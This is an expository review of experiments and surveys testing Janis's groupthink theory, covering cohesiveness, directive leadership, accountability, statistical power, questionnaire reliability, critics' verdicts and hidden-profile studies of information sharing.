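The psychologist M. L. Flowers ran the first of these experiments, which *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed* (Rajakumar, 2019) describes in detail. Flowers formed 40 groups of four from students at Indiana and Syracuse universities. One student in each group played a school superintendent and led the discussion, while the others played a principal, a counsellor and a parent representative. Each group had to decide what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in the classroom.

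Flowers wrote the problem to resemble Janis's cases. It had no obviously best answer, somebody's fate depended on the decision, and the group had to decide immediately while facing a hostile outside group. Each player also received some facts that the others did not have, so the group could learn all the facts only if everyone shared theirs.

Flowers varied two things:

- **Leadership.** Half the leaders learned a "closed" style. They stated their own preference at the start, did not encourage discussion of every option, and stressed that the group had to agree. The other half learned an "open" style, in which they held back their opinion until everyone else had spoken and stressed that the group should hear all viewpoints.
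- **Cohesiveness.** In half the groups the leader recruited acquaintances. In the other half the members were strangers.

These choices combine into four conditions, with about ten groups in each. Each group had 30 minutes. Flowers recorded the discussions and counted how many solutions each group proposed and how many of its facts it used.

Groups with closed leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts than groups with open leaders. Janis's theory predicts that groups of friends with a closed leader would do worst, but friendship made almost no difference. The Good Men Project, drawing on Chris Clearfield and András Tilcsik's book *Meltdown*, reports that groups with open leaders used almost twice as many facts and proposed 25% more solutions, which is a large effect for a few minutes of training.

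Flowers suggested that Janis's theory might have to drop cohesiveness as a critical variable, but also saw other possible reasons for the result. The instructions to leaders may have been strong enough to hide any effect of friendship, and student friends have little of the long professional and social history that Janis's officials shared. Flowers also did not assess the decisions themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment whether closed leaders produced worse decisions about the teacher.

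### Cohesiveness

Later experimenters tried other ways of making groups cohesive. In 1982, Eugene Fodor and Terry Smith offered a reward to the best-performing group and, like Flowers, found no effect of cohesiveness. John Courtright had more success in 1978 with 96 first-year students at the University of Iowa, who met in groups of four for a preliminary discussion. He then kept some groups together and told the members that their questionnaire answers showed they were highly compatible. He moved the other students into new groups and led them to expect less compatibility.

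The groups had 25 minutes to find the best way of recruiting students to the university. Courtright told some that time was short and that they needed to cooperate. He told others that they had plenty of time and that arguing was the best way to solve a problem, and he gave the rest no advice. Among the groups told to cooperate, the cohesive ones disagreed less than the non-cohesive ones. This fits Janis's theory, but it was the only significant result. The quality of the groups' solutions did not differ reliably, although the five raters often disagreed about quality. Courtright still judged the theory "essentially correct", which is a generous reading of one positive result.

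Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, used only false feedback, telling some groups that a personality questionnaire had matched their members well and others that no good match had been possible. Half the groups also received written advice on good decision making. In the main task, Lost at Sea, groups rank the items that survive a ship fire by how much they would help the crew stay alive. Researchers can score the ranking against one made by experts.

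The first analysis found no significant effects. The researchers then sorted all the groups into three levels by how cohesive the members said they were, ignoring which groups they had tried to make cohesive. In this second analysis, groups of medium cohesiveness made the best decisions, while highly cohesive groups without the advice tended to make the worst decisions and disagreed the least. The most cohesive groups were also the most confident.

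That looks much more like groupthink, but it is weaker evidence than the first analysis would have been. Random assignment ensures that groups differ only by chance before the experiment begins, and the researchers lost that protection when they regrouped by members' own ratings. Members also gave these ratings after the discussion. People who have just agreed easily and feel sure of their answer are likely to say that they get on well, so the lack of disagreement could have produced the cohesiveness.

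Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment avoided the problem of groups with no shared past by forming its cohesive groups from students who had worked together on class projects for a semester. She put the other groups together at random. Each of the 52 groups of four decided the order in which a company should lay off six employees. As in Flowers's study, each member held some facts that nobody else had, so a fact that never came up in discussion was a fairly objective sign that the member who held it had kept quiet.

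Janis's theory predicts more self-censorship in cohesive groups, but Leana found less. She thought that people who knew one another might be more comfortable speaking. Her cohesive groups had also practiced working together for a semester, which could have made them better at sharing information whether or not they liked each other. She suggested that future studies separate the effects of cohesion from those of practice.

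Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari reported a similar result the next year from 45 student teams that had competed for about three months in a management simulation. The more cohesive teams reported less self-censorship and discussed more alternatives, but they also discouraged dissent more. In a 1992 experiment, Turner and colleagues also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups.

In 1994 the psychologist Brian Mullen and three colleagues combined the results of nine laboratory studies in a meta-analysis. Esser reports that they found no overall relationship between cohesiveness and the quality of decisions. They did find hints that cohesiveness might harm decisions in large groups, and when it came from members' attraction to one another rather than from commitment to the task or pride in the group. Nine studies are too few to establish these conditions with any confidence.

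An experiment that Paul Bernthal and Chester Insko published in 1993 gives the hint some independent support. They put 138 women students into groups of three and gave them false scores on tests of social skill and problem solving. High social scores were meant to make a group feel socially close, and high problem-solving scores to make it feel good at the task. Rose reports that symptoms of groupthink were associated with social closeness but not with commitment to the task. This could explain why Leana's project teams, which had come together to work, did not censor themselves, but it doesn't explain why Flowers's groups of friends did no worse than strangers.

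It may therefore be true, as a narrower version of Janis's main principle, that liking one another could harm a group's judgment even though caring about a shared task does not. If so, devotion to a company's mission would not alone put its staff in much danger of groupthink.

### Leadership

The evidence on leaders is more consistent. Fodor and Smith gave each group a leader who had scored either high or low on a measure of the need for power, and the groups with high-scoring leaders mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer proposals. Leana, who trained leaders in the way Flowers had, found that groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions. In 1994 Richardson reported that such groups mentioned fewer facts, decided faster, and showed more self-censorship and mindguarding, although the questionnaire that measured the symptoms had reliability problems. Richardson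 also found no clear difference between members who were predisposed to conform and members who were not, so the leader's behavior mattered more than the members' conformity.

Moorhead and Montanari's results were mixed. As Janis would expect, teams with promotional leaders discouraged dissent and thought more highly of their own morality. But they also discussed more alternatives, contrary to his theory.

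Leana also found that groups with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution, yet their members expressed less private agreement with it. They complied without being persuaded, as McCauley thought Kennedy's advisers had. If a chief executive's known optimism has the same effect as directive leadership did in Leana's groups, we should expect employees to be more doubtful in private than in meetings.

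Aldag and Fuller object that the findings on promotional leadership are partly true by definition. A leader instructed to push one option and discourage discussion of the others will lead a group that discusses fewer options. The objection applies strongly to counts of proposed solutions, less to counts of facts, and hardly at all to Leana's finding on private agreement, since the leader's instructions don't determine what members privately think.

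Experimenters have mostly shown that directive leaders change the discussion, and have seldom shown that they make the decision worse. Hearing fewer facts probably hurts a group in an unfamiliar situation, but when the leader already knows the right answer, a longer discussion may only waste time. Peterson (1997), in *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making*, argued from evidence on both elite and experimental groups that directive leadership can help as well as harm. The word "directive" also covers different behaviours. Flowers's open leaders avoided pushing an answer, but they were quite directive about procedure, insisting that everyone else speak first.

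### Procedures, insulation and stress

Janis thought that methodical procedures would protect a cohesive group. Courtright's result and the second analysis by Callaway and Esser both fit this, because in each the cohesive groups with poor procedures disagreed least. A 1993 study by Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori also fits, though they did not design it to test groupthink. Groups that had to decide unanimously made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Under a unanimity rule any dissenter can block a decision, so it is easy to see why even strangers would put pressure on dissenters.

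Callaway, Marriott and Esser (1985), in *Effects of Dominance on Group Decision Making*, found less support. They told all their groups that the members were well matched, and gave half the groups advice on procedure before the Lost at Sea task. Groups that received the advice took longer but did not decide better. Written advice is a weak version of the established organisational norm Janis had in mind, and a group of strangers may ignore such advice.

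The experiment mainly tested Janis's claim that groups suppress criticism to relieve stress. The researchers expected dominant people, who like to argue and persuade, to find disagreement less stressful, so groups of them should have less need of groupthink. These groups did report less anxiety. They also took more time, voiced both more agreement and more disagreement, and made better decisions. This fits the stress explanation, but a simpler explanation is that people who like to argue will argue more, and arguing may improve decisions regardless of its effect on stress.

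Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly studied threat more directly in 1985. They observed 24 groups of business students who ran imaginary companies for six days and confronted them with events such as natural disasters, changes in government policy and terrorist attacks. More costly events caused more stress and made the groups process information more narrowly. The researchers had also expected these events to concentrate influence among fewer members, but this did not happen. Cutting the time for a decision from three hours to 45 minutes had no clear effect on how the groups handled information.

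Only one of the studies in Esser's review, by Moorhead and Montanari, examined insulation. They found that more insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and performed worse, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, these teams felt less invulnerable and consulted experts more. They measured insulation rather than creating it, so they can't rule out that doing badly led teams to cut themselves off or to feel cut off.

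### Accountability

If members seek agreement because it lets them share responsibility for a hard decision, making them answer for the decision might reduce groupthink. Marceline Kroon, Paul 't Hart and Dirk van Kreveld tested this in 1991. Their participants played prison administrators who had to make three decisions after a riot. Some expected to answer for the decisions individually, some as a group, and some not at all.

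Accountable groups found it harder to agree, and their members tried more often to influence one another and shared influence more evenly. They also made better and less risky decisions. Individual accountability had more effect than collective accountability. The finding about decision quality is the least secure, because a single rater compared the groups' decisions with those of two experts, so nobody could check how reliable the ratings were.

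Kroon and van Kreveld ran a second study with Jacob Rabbie in 1992, in which 44 groups of students ranked six applicants to a business school. This time, most of the benefits of accountability appeared only in groups of men. Accountable men shared influence more evenly and kept questioning the group's objectives and procedures throughout the discussion. Among women, influence was most equal in the groups with no accountability, so accountability is not yet a remedy to rely on.

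Kroon and her colleagues also argued that accountability should help only groups that are avoiding a frightening choice. It should not help overoptimistic groups, because people who are sure of success don't mind promising to answer for the result. This was a prediction, not a finding. If it is right, making executives personally accountable would do little to reduce the kind of groupthink critics attribute to AI developers.

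### How the antecedents compare

The table covers the experiments described so far and two more. Gordon Hodson and Richard Sorrentino studied 68 student groups in 1997 and, according to Rose, again found cohesiveness irrelevant. Kyle recruited 192 staff of government and corporate organisations for *Groupthink in decision making*, a 1980 thesis at the University of British Columbia, and put them in groups of four to discuss immigration and capital punishment. Kyle varied leadership, cohesiveness and stress, and concluded that the results did not support groupthink theory. Leadership style had the largest effect on both the atmosphere and the quality of the discussion.

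| Antecedent | Experiments | Direction of results | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesiveness | 10 | Mostly no effect; three found less self-censorship in cohesive groups | Weak; somewhat better for social closeness |
| Promotional leadership | 6 | Nearly all found a narrower discussion under directive leaders | Fairly strong for discussion, weak for decision quality |
| Lack of methodical procedures | 4 | Three partly as predicted, one with no effect on quality | Moderate |
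| Insulation | 1 | Two results as predicted, two opposite | Very little evidence |
| Outside threat or stress | 3, and one indirect | Narrower handling of information; effects on decisions vary | Some |
| Homogeneity | 0 | None | Untested |
| Low self-esteem | 0 | None | Untested |

The counts should not be given equal weight, because Moorhead and Montanari's study appears in three rows and its method shows only which conditions occurred together. The first four rows broadly agree with the case studies, in which leadership and procedure distinguished bad decisions from good ones better than cohesiveness did. Since historians' judgments and student experiments have quite different weaknesses, their agreement on this point is stronger evidence than either result alone.

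### Experiments since 1998

Researchers have tested Janis's antecedents less often since then. In the most ambitious attempt, *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, Park (2000) tried to include every variable in the model. According to Rose, 64 groups of four students spent 50 minutes on a role-play about a complex, non-routine problem, and questionnaires covered all 24 variables. The data confirmed two of 23 predictions. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty tests will give a positive result by chance, so two out of 23 is hardly better than we would expect if the model were entirely false.

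Sixty-four groups are very few for estimating links among 24 variables, so the results don't show that the model is entirely false. Park also acknowledged that the groups' decisions had no real consequences and that their members had not worked together before. Still, Park found support for little of the full causal chain when testing all of it at once on ordinary groups.

In 2001 Norma Ahlfinger and James Esser published an experiment on promotional leadership. Rose reports that leadership affected four of the 15 symptoms and defects. The experiment is very probably the published version of Richardson's study, since the design and main results are so similar, so the table does not count it again.

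Researchers outside the groupthink tradition have also studied leadership. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), in *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information*, found that groups with participative leaders discussed more information than groups with directive ones, which was also Flowers's main result twenty years earlier.

A more recent experiment qualifies it. *Participative or directive leadership behaviors for decision making in crisis management teams* (2022) reports on 72 teams that managed simulated emergencies. Participative leaders made teams more accurate in unfamiliar emergencies, while directive leaders made them more accurate and faster in familiar ones. This experiment measured whether the decisions were right, which Flowers had not done. Nobody has yet aligned a very capable AI system, so the unfamiliar emergency is the closer comparison for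 an AI company's leaders.

### Do the experiments miss groupthink?

Defenders of Janis can reply that student experiments never produced groupthink. Moorhead and Montanari made this complaint about earlier studies, saying that the researchers had failed to create the conditions Janis described and had tested only a few of them. Aldag and Fuller, who criticize the theory, accept much of this complaint. They point out that laboratory groups have no continuing power relations, and describe the experiments as relying exclusively on students and on hypothetical or simulated decisions. Kyle's thesis did not rely exclusively on students, and its results were much the same.

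The complaint about shared history is partly justified for studies that tried to create closeness in a few minutes. But Leana's cohesive groups had worked together for a semester, and all of Moorhead and Montanari's teams for about three months. If Janis were right and the other experiments had merely been too weak, Leana's project groups should have censored themselves more than her random groups, and Moorhead and Montanari's closest teams more than their less cohesive ones. Both studies found the opposite. A defender could still argue that students care little about staying in a class project team, whereas an adviser badly wants to stay in the president's inner circle. This is plausible, but it attributes self-censorship to the value of the position rather than to affection between members, which is much closer to Raven's account of Watergate than to Janis's.

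Some manipulations of cohesiveness may have been weak. Telling strangers that a questionnaire has matched them does not create team spirit. But Courtright, Callaway and Esser, and Leana all checked, and members of the groups they had tried to make cohesive did report feeling more cohesive, so the manipulations had some effect. They may still have been too weak to produce the moderate or high cohesiveness that Janis thought necessary. Janis never specified that level in numbers, so no experimenter can prove that a group reached it.

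The low stakes of the experiments are a harder objection to dismiss. Janis's groups agreed in order to cope with their fear of a vital decision, and a student ranking lifeboat supplies has nothing to fear. Experimenters can't ethically make participants believe that thousands of people will die if they choose badly. Gladstein and Reilly's six-day simulation and Turner and colleagues' threat of public embarrassment are about the most pressure they have applied. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a war cabinet, but better evidence about ordinary business meetings, to which people now most often apply the word "groupthink".

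The tasks were also flawed. Esser thinks a good task would matter to the participants, require them to think up options, and have no answer that everyone recognises as correct once somebody mentions it. Ranking tasks such as Lost at Sea supply all the options in advance, so a group can't show the first defect on Janis's list, a failure to survey the alternatives. Callaway and Esser's second task, a puzzle about a horse trader, had a single right answer and produced no sign of groupthink. Open-ended tasks such as Courtright's let groups show this defect, but the quality of their answers is hard to score.

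### Why the number of groups matters

The remaining reply is statistical, and it is the theory's best. Flowers studied 160 people in 40 groups, but each group produced only one list of proposals and one decision, so the experiment has only 40 observations of group outcomes.

Much the same holds when researchers question each member separately. Four people who have just sat through the same discussion, under the same leader, will tend to give similar answers. If one talkative member made everybody cautious, all four answers reflect that single accident. Statisticians express the loss of information with a simple formula:

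effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of people in each group, and *r* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike members of the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than people from different groups, and 1 if they all give the same answer. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, Flowers's 160 people would count as 160 ÷ 2.5, or 64, independent people. With a correlation of 1, they would count as 40, the number of groups.

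An analyst who treats all 160 participants as independent will be too confident in any difference that appears. Counting groups instead is correct, but it leaves the study with low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. If cohesiveness shifted a group's result by half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, a standard test comparing 20 cohesive groups with 20 others would detect it only about one time in three. To detect it four times in five, an experimenter would need about 64 groups of each kind, or 512 people in groups of four. Leana's 52 groups were among the larger samples in this literature.

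Janis's theory is even harder to test than this suggests, because he thought cohesiveness was harmful only in combination with other faults. Flowers's experiment had ten groups in each condition. If friendship had shifted the groups with closed leaders by a full standard deviation and left the rest unchanged, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that the effect of friendship depended on the leader. Courtright's experiment was smaller, with 96 students in 24 groups across six conditions, so his one significant result compares about four groups with four others.

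Testing all seven antecedents together would be practically impossible. If each could be present or absent, there would be 128 combinations, and ten four-person groups for each combination would require 5,120 people. Researchers therefore test the theory in pieces, so a defender who insists on the complete set of antecedents can dismiss almost any experiment.

Low power explains why a single study might find no effect of cohesiveness, but not why three studies found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. An effect too small to detect should still tend to point in the predicted direction. Low power also doesn't explain why experiments of the same size repeatedly detected an effect of leadership. That effect must be fairly large to have shown up so often, although small studies that reach significance usually exaggerate effects, so Flowers's "almost twice as many facts" may be an overestimate.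 If cohesiveness does have the effect Janis predicted in groups like these, it is probably much weaker than the effect of a leader who announces the answer first.

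## Questionnaires, symptom counts and the verdicts of reviewers

Larger samples would not settle the matter unless researchers could also tell which groups have groupthink. Historians infer the symptoms from documents, and experimenters mostly count facts and proposals, which are indirect signs. Park (1990), in *A Review of Research on Groupthink*, complained that researchers often measured it in unsuitable ways. According to Esser, the main difficulty Park saw was that most of the symptoms are private. An observer can watch one member pressure another, but can't see that a member feels invulnerable or is keeping a doubt to himself. Park therefore recommended asking the members.

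### Asking the members

By 1998 only two questionnaire studies had covered all eight symptoms. Moorhead and Montanari gave their student teams 24 questions, about three for each symptom, with answers on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". They had 197 respondents. Richardson had 284 respondents and used the Groupthink Index, a questionnaire that a publisher sells for management training, with five questions on each symptom.

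If five questions all measure self-censorship, people who score high on one of them should tend to score high on the others. Psychologists call this internal consistency, a form of reliability, and usually measure it with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. When the answers to each question vary by about the same amount, it works out as

alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them. An alpha of 0 means that the answers have nothing in common. Researchers usually want at least .70.

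Moorhead and Montanari's scales had alphas from .55 to .77, which is mediocre. The Groupthink Index had an alpha of .70 overall, but its separate symptom scales ranged from .02 to .46. The .70 is less reassuring than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of questions. Forty questions reach .70 when the average correlation between them is only about .055. Five questions drawn at random from that set would have an alpha of a little over .2, which is near the middle of the range for the eight symptom scales. Grouping the questions by symptom therefore seems to have made them little more consistent than random grouping would have.

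Unreliable measures also hide real effects. A measured correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability. If a symptom had a true correlation of .50 with bad decisions, a scale with a reliability of .46 would show about .34, and one with a reliability of .02 would show about .07. A null result from such a scale is therefore weak evidence against Janis, but the scale also can't establish that a particular group has the symptom.

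Researchers have also used factor analysis to check whether the eight symptoms are distinct. This technique groups questions whose answers rise and fall together and attributes each group to an underlying factor. Eight distinct symptoms should produce eight factors, but no study has found that many.

| Data | Respondents | What the analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| Moorhead and Montanari, early version | 61 | Five factors |
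| Moorhead and Montanari, 1986 | 197 | Four: invulnerability with a low view of outsiders; morality with unanimity and rationalization; self-censorship; discouragement of dissent |
| Richardson's data, as analysed by Esser | 284 | Three: being objective and open-minded; procedures that encourage debate; belief that the majority is right, with pressure on dissenters |
| Choi and Kim, six symptoms only | 108 | Two: pressure on dissenters with rationalization and self-censorship; morality with unanimity and invulnerability |

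Finding fewer than eight factors would not by itself hurt the theory much, since Janis grouped the symptoms under three headings. A more troubling result is that the groupings match neither his headings nor one another. Collective rationalization fell on the same factor as morality and unanimity among Moorhead and Montanari's students, but Choi and Kim found it on the opposite factor from both. Esser thought the symptoms might not be conceptually distinct, or the questionnaires might be at fault.

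### Symptoms that went with success

Choi and Kim's study deserves more attention than the others because its respondents were employees. They came from 30 teams in five large corporations, in departments such as sales, planning and finance. Each team first agreed on a crisis it had faced in the past year that involved threat, surprise and time pressure. Members then separately answered questions about how the team had decided, what it had done and how well things had turned out.

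The six symptom questions had a combined reliability of only .25, because they split into two sets that behaved in opposite ways. Teams that reported pressure on dissenters, rationalization and self-censorship also reported more defects in their decision making (a correlation of .44), as Janis would expect. Teams that reported unanimity, a feeling of invulnerability and a belief in their own morality reported fewer defects and better performance (a correlation of .47 with performance). If that is right, adding up the symptoms to get a groupthink score makes little sense, because some cancel others out.

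The second set of results is less secure than the first. Its three questions had a reliability of only .45, and Choi and Kim divided the symptoms this way after seeing the data. To reduce the effect of people giving similar answers to every question, they compared the symptoms reported by half of each team with the results reported by the other half. But both halves knew how the crisis had ended. A team that has come through a crisis well has good reason to feel united and hard to beat, so the success may have produced the symptoms.

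Aldag and Fuller describe experiments that show how strong this hindsight effect can be. Researchers told people that a group had done well or badly, and those who heard that it had done badly were more likely to report that its members had been unwilling to listen to one another. A questionnaire that people fill in after a failure may therefore record their theory of why groups fail.

A survey of an AI company's staff today would partly avoid this problem because nobody yet knows whether the company will succeed at alignment, but it would still need better questions. Esser points out that members who are asked what their colleagues believe are in the same position as the outside observer whom Park distrusted. He would ask each person only about his or her own beliefs and behaviour, then add up the answers. This should work for self-censorship if the survey is anonymous. It works less well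 for an illusion of invulnerability, since people under an illusion will report only that they feel safe. The researcher needs separate evidence about the danger to call that feeling an illusion.

### How many symptoms make a case

In 1989 Janis demanded that practically all the elements of groupthink be present, which is hard to reconcile with his 1982 book. Rose quotes a passage from it in which Janis wrote that "even when some symptoms are absent, others may be so pronounced" that the usual bad consequences will follow. Janis's statements therefore support both a strict and a loose reading of the theory.

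Aldag and Fuller insist on the strict reading, in which the theory's elements form a causal chain and a study that finds only some of them counts against it. They argue that anyone who prefers a loose reading has to say which elements are specific to groupthink. Believing that a decision is right and wanting consensus are common in all kinds of groups and can be useful. Mindguards and self-censorship better distinguish groupthink from ordinary discussion.

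Esser and Lindoerfer, who coded the Challenger report, defended a loose reading by treating groupthink as a syndrome that is easier to recognise when most of its elements are present. Some symptoms may have no chance to appear. A group without an enemy has nobody to stereotype, and a group without outside sources of information has little for a mindguard to keep out. Requiring all eight symptoms therefore seems too rigid. But doctors who diagnose a syndrome from some of its signs can compare the patient with healthy people, while groupthink researchers have no figures for how common the symptoms are in ordinary groups.

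Suppose four friends who own a bookshop decide to open a second one. The first shop has done well, so they feel confident about the next. They think bookshops are good for a town. One of them wonders about the rent but says nothing because the others are so keen, and the others assume that everyone agrees. An investigator could find four of the eight symptoms here: invulnerability, belief in the group's morality, self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity. But nobody will investigate unless the shop closes, and the decision will then be called a case of groupthink.

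The meaning of a symptom count depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight symptoms appears in 30% of ordinary groups, independently of the others. Then 94% of ordinary groups would show at least one symptom, 74% at least two and 45% at least three, but about one in 800 would show seven or more. Real symptoms are unlikely to be independent, and nobody knows the true percentages, though the psychologist Robert Baron has argued that the symptoms are widespread. Still, under similar assumptions, finding two or three symptoms in a company is almost no evidence of groupthink.

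Even finding all eight symptoms of groupthink can mislead. Five of the case studies that Rose lists as covering only symptoms report all eight. One of those five examines the Iran hostage rescue, which Tetlock's team judged to be a vigilant decision.

Turner and Pratkanis distinguish three interpretations of how the antecedents lead to groupthink. Groupthink might require all of them, it might grow stronger as more of them are present, or it might take a different form depending on which ones a group has. They say that no published study supports either of the first two and that the third fits the evidence best. The third fits partly because almost any result is consistent with it unless a researcher says beforehand what a given combination of antecedents should produce.

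### What reviewers concluded

The harshest review is Fuller and Aldag's *Organizational Tonypandy* (1998). They accuse groupthink researchers of "Tonypandy", their term for when knowledgeable people fail to speak out against a widely accepted false belief.

| Review | View of the evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Park, 1990 | Few studies, covering few of the variables, often with unsuitable measures | Test the whole model with better statistics |
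| Aldag and Fuller, 1993 | No study tested the full model, and none had results that all agreed with it | Build a broader model, but don't abandon groupthink yet |
| Esser, 1998 | Some good cases, but too little research for a verdict | Improve the measures and continue |
| Fuller and Aldag, 1998 | Remarkably little support after 25 years | Give up the model's constraints and study group decisions in general |
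| Rose, 2011 | Mixed, with only a few of 24 variables adequately tested | Clarify the theory and test Janis's remedies |
| Aldag, 2022 | Nothing since 1998 has changed the negative verdict | Use Janis's advice where it suits the situation, without accepting his theory |

The reviewers mostly agree about the findings but disagree about who has to prove what. Turner and Pratkanis note that the contributors to a 1998 journal issue on groupthink, who included Esser as well as Fuller and Aldag, drew contradictory conclusions from the same evidence. Fuller and Aldag think that the evidence should by now support a theory that textbooks present as fact. Esser thinks the theory has not yet been tested fairly, because researchers have done few tests and used poor instruments. In his view, failing to find all eight symptoms with a questionnaire that can't measure them proves very little.

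Esser's patience was easier to defend in 1998 than it is now. Fewer than two dozen empirical studies existed then, and by 2011 Rose could find only 15 experiments. Park's 2000 experiment supported two of 23 predictions, and Aldag points out that seven of the other results were statistically significant in the opposite direction. If none of the 23 relationships existed, chance alone should produce fewer than one such result, so the data appear to contradict parts of the model. Park concluded that Janis's predictions were partially correct, which Aldag considers far too kind.

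As in other questionnaire studies, members in Park's study who thought well of their group may have rated both its closeness and its decision making highly, which would make closeness look beneficial. The seven results that were the opposite of what the model predicts are still stronger evidence against the model than a lack of support would be, but they don't show that closeness improves decisions.

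In a later article, Aldag reaffirms as his own view the severe conclusion that he and Fuller reached in 1998, when they described themselves as playing devil's advocate. He offers two explanations for the theory's survival. One is that people shrug at supportive findings and treat contrary ones as heresy, which is hard to test and a little convenient for a critic. The other, that Janis told very good stories about famous disasters, seems enough. The word "groupthink" is also useful in politics. Aldag notes that Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, used it 15 times when giving evidence to Parliament about the government's response to Covid-19.

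### Aldag and Fuller's general model

Aldag and Fuller's 1993 review proposed replacing Janis's model with the general group problem-solving model, which has the same overall order. Features of the decision, the group and its setting influence how members see the group and treat one another. This in turn influences how the group defines the problem, generates options and chooses among them, which affects the results.

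The new model differs from Janis's in three main ways. It uses neutral terms, such as "number of alternatives" instead of "too few alternatives", so a researcher can find that a group did well. It includes outcomes other than the quality of the decision, such as whether people accept the decision, carry it out and would work together again. It also takes account of politics, since members may want promotion, belong to a faction or have struck a deal before the meeting. A member may stay silent before a majority vote simply because he knows he has already lost.

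These additions help explain cases that Janis's theory handles poorly, such as an adviser who keeps quiet to protect his career. The timing of agreement also matters in the model. Every group has to agree eventually to reach a decision, so agreement is a fault only if it comes before the group has examined its options. Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt had already made this criticism of Janis in 1980.

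Aldag and Fuller's model explains much less than Janis's. It has more than 50 variables, about twice as many as his, and they admit that it gives few guidelines about which matter most. They call it primarily descriptive and doubt that anyone could test all of it at once. No result could refute it, because it doesn't predict that any particular cause will have any particular effect. Someone investigating a company can use it as a checklist of things to ask about, but not as an alternative explanation to groupthink.

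### Whyte's two explanations

Glen Whyte, a management researcher and not the journalist who coined the word "groupthink", has offered more definite alternatives. In 1989 he proposed prospect polarization, which starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. One of its findings is that people tend to gamble when they see a choice as one between losses. Suppose that a firm can close a factory and certainly lose 100 jobs, or attempt a rescue with a 40% chance of saving every job and a 60% chance of losing 200. The average loss from attempting the rescue is higher, at 120 jobs, but many people will prefer it because it might save them all.

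Whyte's explanation of a fiasco then has three steps:

1. The group sees its decision as a choice between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it, so most members privately favour the gamble.
2. Discussion makes the group's preference more extreme in the direction that members already favoured, an effect called group polarization.
3. Pressure for uniformity brings the remaining members into line.

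Whyte's account explains why the groups in Janis's cases so often chose the risky option, which Janis's own theory leaves rather vague. A desire to agree could just as easily unite a group around a timid choice. Whyte's account also doesn't depend on the members being close, and it fits Kramer's portrait of Kennedy, for whom cancelling the Bay of Pigs invasion meant a certain political loss. The account's first step is its weak point, because an analyst can describe the same decision as a chance to gain something, in this case the removal of Castro. The account can be tested only if the records show how the members saw the choice at the time.

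Whyte (1998), in *Recasting Janis's Groupthink Model*, argued that groups become careless and prone to risk-taking largely because their collective efficacy, the shared belief in their own ability, far exceeds what they can do. This overconfidence may also lead them to see decisions as choices between losses and encourage faults in how they are organised. They then converge on an option that is likely to fail.

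An AI developer that has repeatedly done what outsiders thought impossible could come to overestimate its abilities, even if its staff were not especially close. But Whyte's theory applies only when confidence exceeds ability, and inferring overconfidence from a later failure is circular. Researchers would have to measure ability separately before the outcome is known, for example by comparing a team's past forecasts with its results.

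The theory also has little direct evidence behind it. Koerber and Neck (2003), in *Groupthink and sports*, applied it to the Major League Baseball umpires' decision to resign in 1999 and found that high collective efficacy was important. This is one case, analysed after the event, and it has the same limits as the case studies of Janis's theory. Choi and Kim's results point the other way, since the teams that felt invulnerable reported doing better. Those teams also reported fewer decision defects, so it is hard to reconcile the two findings by supposing that confidence helps a team carry out a plan but makes it worse at judging whether the plan is wise.

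### The value of a theory that may be wrong

Esser defends groupthink theory mainly for the research it has prompted. Researchers trying to test or repair it produced McCauley's distinction between compliance and internalization, 't Hart's account of overoptimistic groups and the Q-sort comparisons of different kinds of failure. Even Aldag and Fuller grant it this value, comparing Janis with Abraham Maslow and Jean Piaget, whose theories of human needs and child development stimulated the research that later challenged them.

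This is a good reason for psychologists to have studied groupthink, but no reason to believe that a particular group suffers from it. Esser concedes that researchers have not independently tested most of the ideas from the case studies. The same applies to Janis's advice. A leader may do well to invite criticism and hold back their own opinion even if closeness among a group's members is harmless, and Aldag still recommends such measures for new groups that face very stressful decisions. Rose wanted researchers to test the remedies directly, which would be useful whether or not Janis was right about the cause.

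## Experiments on shared and unshared information

Janis and most of his rivals assume that something pushes a group's members toward agreement, such as a wish for harmony, a forceful leader or fear for a career. Since 1985, psychologists have shown that a group can reach a bad consensus without any such push, simply because its members know different things and don't tell one another.

Suppose three managers must choose between plans A and B using nine equally important facts. Six facts favour A, and each manager knows a different two of them. The other three favour B, and all the managers know them. Each manager therefore knows two facts for A and three for B, and prefers B. They meet, find that they agree, and choose B, although the nine facts together favour A.

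None of these managers has hidden a doubt or given in to a boss. If one manager had mentioned her two facts for A, the other two would each have known four facts for A and three for B, and would have changed their minds. (She would still have preferred B, having heard nothing new.) But people who already agree on B have little reason to discuss the merits of A.

### The student president

In a task that psychologists call a hidden profile, the best option becomes clear only when group members pool facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, reported the first hidden profile experiment. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president, each described by sixteen facts. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. The remaining facts were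 neutral.

In some groups every member read everything. In the others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones. One version also made B look attractive by giving every member all of B's good points and only one of the bad ones. Together the four members still had every fact about every candidate. The researchers warned all the students that their colleagues might have different information, and took the descriptions away so that members had to discuss the candidates from memory.

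Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion slightly worsened members' judgement in the version that favoured B, where the share preferring him rose from 61% to 75%. After discussion, members of the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most had read those points at the start. The seven groups with divided information that chose A had all begun with at least two members who preferred him.

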